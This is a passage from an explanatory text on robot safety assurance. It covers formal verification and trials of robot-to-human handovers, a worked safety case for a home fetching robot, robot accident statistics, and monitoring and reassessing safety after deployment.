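A new trial should include people who aren't ready, using a soft object that can fall without hurting anyone. If someone looks at the object and has a hand on it but isn't yet taking the weight, the robot relies on the pressure sensor alone to prevent a drop. If each sensor is wrong 5% of the time, as the researchers originally guessed, the probability that all three report readiness is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Over ten independent rounds of readings, the probability that at least one allows the release rises to 37%. So although repeated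 readings help people who are ready, they endanger people who aren't. The team needs to measure how often each sensor wrongly reports readiness, which the original trial couldn't do.

The team should also use the adjusted models to make a prediction before collecting new data. For example, it could recruit older people and first measure how hard they pull. If 14 of 98 pulls were too weak instead of 7, the formula would predict a success rate of 81%. A result near 81% would support the models, because the prediction could have been wrong. If only 60% of handovers succeeded, something else must make them harder for this group.

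Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, propose a similar standard for automated vehicles. Two of them, Pipe and Eder, also worked on the BERT 2 study. Schwammberger and colleagues point out that the BERT 2 study used "corroborate" to mean that results are consistent. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word more strictly, for a claim that has survived an attempt to refute it. They suggest testing a system at the limits of the assumptions behind a proof. For BERT 2, that would have meant testing the handover with a person who looks away or lets go, which the proof assumed would never happen.

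Data on uncooperative people would help with such tests. *Datasheet for the Handover Failure Detection Dataset*, by Thoduka, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, describes a dataset intended to help robots detect failures that the person may cause in handovers to and from the robot.

Newer handover software may also lack a simple rule to model. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a handover model trained on data from people who operated a robot remotely during a crafting task. If such a model decides when to let go, a team can't calculate its success rate from three sensor errors. The team would have to test the whole system with many different people and measure how often it lets go too early or too late.

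### Later uses of the approach

Methods used together don't always check each other. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) used different methods for different parts of a simulated Mars rover and left the linking of their results for future work. This covers more of the system, but a mistake in one model may go unnoticed if no other method examines the same part. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) argues for using several methods on each component, but its example uses only ordinary testing for the detection component.

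Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied the corroborative approach to five robots that move items around a public cloakroom. One requirement was that the robots stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, in which external cameras tracked the robots' positions. The team built the formal models from the simulation data.

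The simulations and the physical trials all showed robots entering the forbidden zone. In the 200-second trials, a robot was in the zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11. The researchers expected differences because the robots move randomly and small simulation errors add up. Five trials are too few to measure these differences well. The researchers reported the gap instead of adjusting the simulation until it matched, which makes the agreement about the violation more convincing than the matching percentages for BERT 2. The result justifies redesigning the robots' behaviour, but it isn't good enough to estimate how long they would block the exit.

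Perhaps few development teams can make such comparisons. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey, found that simulation-based testing was the most common way to check autonomous functions during development, at 20%. Automated analysis of models, which includes model checking, was the least common, at 3%.

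## Making the safety case and keeping it true in use

A safety case explains in writing why a robot is safe to work in a particular place. It is needed because force measurements, a model checker's output and a trial with 30 people don't establish this by themselves. It has four parts. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the arm can't break the user's finger". The *evidence* is what the team has measured, proved or observed. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. The *assumptions* are things the team hasn't shown but needs to be true, for example that nobody will put a hand behind the arm's elbow, where the team didn't measure the force.

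Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation is a common format for this. A *defeater* is a possibility that would invalidate the argument if it were true.

### A short case for a robot that fetches things

An 81-year-old woman lives alone in a ground-floor flat and uses a walking frame. A company wants to give her a wheeled robot with one light arm. About ten times a day, it would fetch her post, her glasses case or a plastic cup and hold it out to her. The main claim of the safety case is that, in this flat, with this user and her adult visitors, the robot is safe enough to fetch cool, unbreakable objects of up to 500 grams.

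The argument is that the robot could hurt someone in four ways. It could hit or trap them, they could be wrong about whether it can move, it could go where they don't expect it, or they could fail to notice that it is making a mistake. Each way becomes a branch (the numbers are illustrative):

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The arm never presses on anyone with more than 32 newtons, half the adult limit for the face | Calculation, then measurements at 20 places in the flat | This is low enough for her skin, bones and balance | A bruise, a skin tear or a stumble after a gentler contact |
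| Modes | After a stop, the robot stays still until someone presses "go on", and nine in ten users still know this a month after training | Model checking of the program that controls the motors; unannounced questions in a trial | People who give the right answer also act on it | Users reach for the gripper while the robot can still move |
| Predictability | Nine in ten users can tell which side the robot will pass on, two seconds before it does | A trial with 30 people over 75 in their own homes | Users look up in time when nobody is testing them | Sidesteps and near-contacts in the hallway |
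| Reliance | Nine in ten trained users notice a wrong grasp within two seconds | One staged failure per person after 100 normal fetches | People are as attentive after 1,000 fetches as after 100 | Users at home miss more than one staged failure in ten |

Writing out the safety case shows where changing the design would help more than gathering further evidence. Suppose the robot makes a wrong grasp once in 200 fetches, or about 18 times a year. About two of these errors a year go unnoticed if the user misses one in ten, and about seven if she misses four in ten. A single unnoticed error with a kettle could scald her, so restricting the robot to cool, unbreakable objects would do more for her safety than another trial of her attention. She could still slip on water spilled from a plastic cup, so the cup should have a lid.

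Three of the branches hold only if the person in the room has had the training. A neighbour who comes in to water the plants may misread a pause, step the wrong way and fail to recognise a wrong grasp. Only the contact branch still protects the neighbour, so its evidence has to be the strongest.

### Claims about people that can fail

A claim in a safety case is better if a trial can prove it wrong, as with "Trained users notice a wrong grasp within two seconds in nine of ten cases." The claim "Users trust the robot" is poor because it is unclear what result would refute it.

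The team still has to define its terms. "Trained" might mean half an hour with a technician four weeks earlier. A "wrong grasp" might mean picking up the wrong object or holding the right one in a way that will let it fall. "Notice" has to mean something an observer can detect, such as pressing stop or calling out. A "case" should be the first unannounced failure that a person encounters.

The two-second limit for noticing a problem should depend on how soon the robot could hurt the user. If the robot holds the object still for three seconds before reaching over the user's lap, someone who notices within two seconds has at least one second left to press stop. If the robot reaches over immediately, users could meet the limit in a trial and still get hurt.

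The claim also determines the size of the trial. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten users notice the failure, the team needs a trial in which all of 29 people notice it, or all but one of 46. A trial with 30 people supports the claim only if everyone notices. If 27 of the 30 notice, the true share could still be well below nine in ten.

Other vague claims can be rewritten the same way. "Users can always stop the robot" might become "every user in the trial stops the robot within three seconds while sitting in their usual chair, in the dark, with either hand". "Users feel comfortable" might become "at most one user in ten steps back or grabs the furniture when the robot passes".

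### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains even if every branch is sound. Engineers can estimate it, but whether it is acceptable is not a technical question. The employer decides in a factory, where a labour inspector can intervene, but in a home the manufacturer often decides alone. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess certain high-risk ones, including some whose safety functions rely on machine learning.

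The user can accept a risk to herself, as she does when she climbs on a chair to reach a shelf, but she can't accept one on her neighbour's behalf. Without the robot she may go on climbing the chair, so a fair assessment compares her risk with the robot to her risk without it.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a one-in-a-million risk of death per year is broadly acceptable, and that members of the public should have to tolerate at most one in 10,000. For a robot that fetches things ten times a day, these limits allow one death per 3.65 billion fetches and one per 36.5 million. No user trial can show that a robot meets either limit, so the safety case has to rely mainly on physical limits, such as an arm too light and slow to cause a fatal injury.

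### The charge of confirmation bias

A team that sets out to argue that its robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, makes this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

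Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones, written largely by the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Other defenders have changed the method itself. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask those writing a case to record possible defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and answer them. Leveson's own method can identify the hazards that a safety case has to address, so a team can use both.

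These replies are reasonable, but a column of defeaters helps only if somebody tries to make them happen. A team will most easily think of the defeaters it can already answer. The company could lend an outside group the robot and a furnished flat for a week, and pay the group for each serious flaw it finds in the argument. The safety case should include the group's findings and any failed trials.

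### What accident records add

Accident records are a useful test of a safety case because nobody collected them to support it. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, and 34 involved robots that were fixed in place. Maintenance came up in 42% of the cases from the first 13 years and 73% of those from the last 13. But the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

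Layne cites investigations that show how such deaths happen. In one, a robotic platform struck a worker because a light sensor had been accidentally tripped. In another, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The researchers call for safety systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers.

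*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, published in November 2025, gives the clearest figure on restarts. It sorted 303 accident reports into seven types, and "unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60% of them, which supports giving modes their own branch in the safety case. Sensor and signal errors became more frequent in the later years, which is a reason not to rely on a single sensor.

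The records also show gaps in the example case. Its contact branch covers only the arm, but mobile robots mostly injure legs and feet, so the company needs a claim about what happens when a wheel hits someone's foot. No branch covers someone falling over the robot while it is parked. For an 81-year-old with a walking frame, a robot parked in a dark hallway may be a greater danger than its arm. At least 202 of the 1,076 Ohio compensation claims studied by Suresh and colleagues involved a robot without power. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of all claims and 30% of the costs, though five falls in construction accounted for about half of those costs.

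### Hours, near misses and homes

We can't tell from these records whether working with robots is becoming safer. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% from 2001 to 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The number of people working near robots may also have changed. US deaths stayed at seven to nine in most five-year periods while robot installations worldwide rose steeply. That suggests fewer deaths per robot, but this measure counts a robot in a locked cage the same as one that hands parts to a worker.

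*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Manufacturing had 89% of the industrial robots and 355 of the accidents, so it had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. The work in manufacturing might be more dangerous, or operators might just spend more hours beside the robots.

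The missing figure is hours of exposure, the time people spend within reach of a working robot. Suppose one model injures ten people in a million such hours and another injures two in 50,000. The second has caused fewer injuries but at four times the rate. Even a long record without injuries can be weak evidence of safety. Claims Journal reports 65,000 hours of operation for Agility's robots. If people had been within reach for all of those hours and nobody had been hurt, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 21,700 hours, or one per full-time worker every 11 years.

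Near misses are also absent, because someone who pulls her hand away in time has no reason to file a compensation claim, yet her experience would reveal the hazard before anyone got hurt. Injuries go unreported too. Suresh and colleagues mention workers who fear retaliation or don't understand the system, and Layne probably missed some deaths because robots had no separate code and he had to search the descriptions for keywords.

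All these American data come from workplaces, so none of the three collections would include an incident in which the fetching robot knocked over its owner or her neighbour.

### Incidents and disputes outside the factory

Few humanoid robots are in homes yet. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reports that most work in confined industrial spaces, such as car factories and warehouses. A lack of reported injuries in homes is therefore no evidence that humanoids are safe there.

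A video that Ulanoff discussed in June 2026 shows a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest. A video can't establish what the robot's sensors detected, and it often can't establish whether a person was steering, so investigators would need the robot's log. Whatever the cause, the incident disproves any claim that a robot like this can perform safely among children without a barrier.

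A woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its food delivery robots knocked her to the ground in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant in a university garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She wasn't a customer or an operator, so training users would not have protected her.

In a November 2025 lawsuit, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, alleged that the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Whatever a court decides about the dismissal, an independent laboratory could measure the robots' force. If Figure published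 a safety case with such measurements, outsiders would not have to rely on either side's word about the danger.

### Linking formal results to the case

A safety case can become outdated when a team changes the robot but forgets to update the argument. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of this updating. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A small safety program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a second. One model checker examines the program's logic, and another calculates probabilities, such as the chance of the robot entering a forbidden zone.

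Whenever an engineer saves a new version of the requirements for the second model checker, the software reruns the checks and rewrites that part of the safety case. Each requirement becomes a claim with its result attached. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results by hand.

This keeps old results out of the case, but it can't ensure that a claim matches the formula behind it. One of the claims is that warning-level radiation *always* makes the robot switch to its cautious mode. The formula only requires the warning level and the cautious mode to occur together at some point. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy it. To match the claim, the formula would have to be roughly:

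always (warning → eventually cautious mode)

The mismatch may be harmless here, because the first model checker verifies that the correct speed command follows each radiation reading. But software that generates the safety case automatically would repeat such an error with every update, so somebody has to compare each formula with its sentence.

The researchers also plan to keep checking claims after deployment, but so far they have built only the part for the design stage. Each claim could have a monitor and a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and would reopen if the monitor detected a violation or the confidence fell too low. After a change, the team would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide what to recheck first based on cost and importance for safety. A home version would also need different rules about obeying people, because the nuclear robot ignores its operator's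 commands in the cautious and emergency modes, whereas a home robot must always obey "stop".

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) connects proofs, simulation results and runtime monitors to a single set of requirements, so that a safety case can cite all three. One demonstration, published in June 2026, shows why combining them is useful. Software planned routes for three simulated ground robots so that each would reach its goal and avoid obstacles. It then scored the routes the robots took, and a positive score meant the route met the requirement. Two robots scored 0.199 and 0.999, but the third scored −0.04, a slight violation even though its plan was correct. The demonstrations deal with terrain, obstacles and other robots, so claims about what people notice or expect would still need evidence from trials.

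### What to monitor in use

The company can test the weakest assumptions in the example case only after the robot has moved in. The robot's log can help, but most signals have more than one explanation:

| What the log shows | Possible explanations | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses stop more often | The robot makes more mistakes, or something has frightened her | Check the grasps before each stop and ring her |
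| She presses stop less often | The robot makes fewer mistakes, or she has stopped watching | Stage a harmless failure |
| She presses "go on" within a second of every stop | Needless stops have taught her not to look | Find out what causes the stops |
| Protective stops become more frequent | A dirty sensor, moved furniture or more visitors | Test the sensor and update the map |
| She complains or uses the robot less | Pain, fear or inconvenience | Visit her and watch a few fetches |

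The second row is the easiest to misread, because a falling number of interventions looks like progress but may mean that users are missing failures. The company should stage failures in many homes and keep checking whether at least nine in ten users notice them.

The company has to measure the counts relative to the number of fetches and allow for chance. Suppose a robot normally makes two protective stops per 100 fetches. In a week with 70 fetches, five or more stops would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time, so five is a sensible threshold for one home. With 1,000 homes, though, about 14 would reach it every week with nothing wrong, so the company should first look for homes that reach it repeatedly, or for many homes that reach it after the same update.

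Users could press a "that was close" button to report some of the near misses that accident records lack. Privacy limits what else the company can record. It can keep modes, speeds, forces and button presses without keeping video of someone's living room, and the user could decide after each incident whether to share a short clip.

### Detecting use outside the tested conditions

The log is less useful if the robot works in conditions nobody tested. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study how to recognise when people use a system in ways its designers didn't plan for. Their example is an automated insulin pump whose user eats without entering the food. For each of five patients, they trained software on glucose and insulin readings to distinguish periods after an unannounced snack from other periods.

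The software was right 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The data came from only 7 to 18 snacks per patient. The researchers turned these into hundreds of images, but images from the same snack are not independent evidence.

A detector that is right 65% of the time would be too inaccurate for a home robot. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fetches are outside the tested conditions and the detector is equally accurate on fetches inside and outside them. It would catch six or seven of the ten but also give about 350 false alarms, so only one alarm in 54 would be real.

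Simple checks would work better for the conditions the company can measure. The robot can weigh an object and refuse anything over 500 grams, stay out of rooms that aren't on its approved map, and stop if the light is too dim for its camera. It is harder to detect that the person giving the orders is a visitor, or that the user is drowsy from new medication, so the contact branch has to protect people in those situations.

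### Changes that reopen the case

The Texas Department of Insurance advises employers to assess the risks both before and after they install or update a robotic system. For the fetching robot, the company could decide in advance which branches each change affects:

| Change | Contact | Modes | Predictability | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new grasping model | Holds if the speed and force limits still work | Holds | Uncertain | Redo |
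| A longer gripper | Redo | Holds | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A grandchild moves in | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| The robot starts working in the kitchen | Redo | Uncertain | Redo | Redo |
| The user's eyesight gets worse | Holds | Uncertain | Redo | Redo |

A software update is the change people are most likely to overlook, because the robot looks the same afterward. A new grasping model may make fewer mistakes but different ones. If the old model dropped objects and the new one picks up the wrong object without dropping it, users who noticed the old failures may miss the new ones. The company has to repeat the trial with staged failures even if the new model scores better in every laboratory test.

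The company can install the update in a few homes first, but this reveals only large problems. Ten homes produce about 700 fetches in a week, in which the old model would make three or four wrong grasps. If the new model makes seven, it may be twice as bad, or the difference may be chance. The company should also tell users what has changed, let them postpone the update, and be able to restore the old version.

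The last row of the table is different because nobody has changed the robot, so no update or order form will alert the company. The company could arrange a visit every six months to repeat a few of the original tests, such as asking the user which side the robot will pass on and whether it can start by itself. If she can no longer answer correctly, the company can set the robot to move only after she has sat down.
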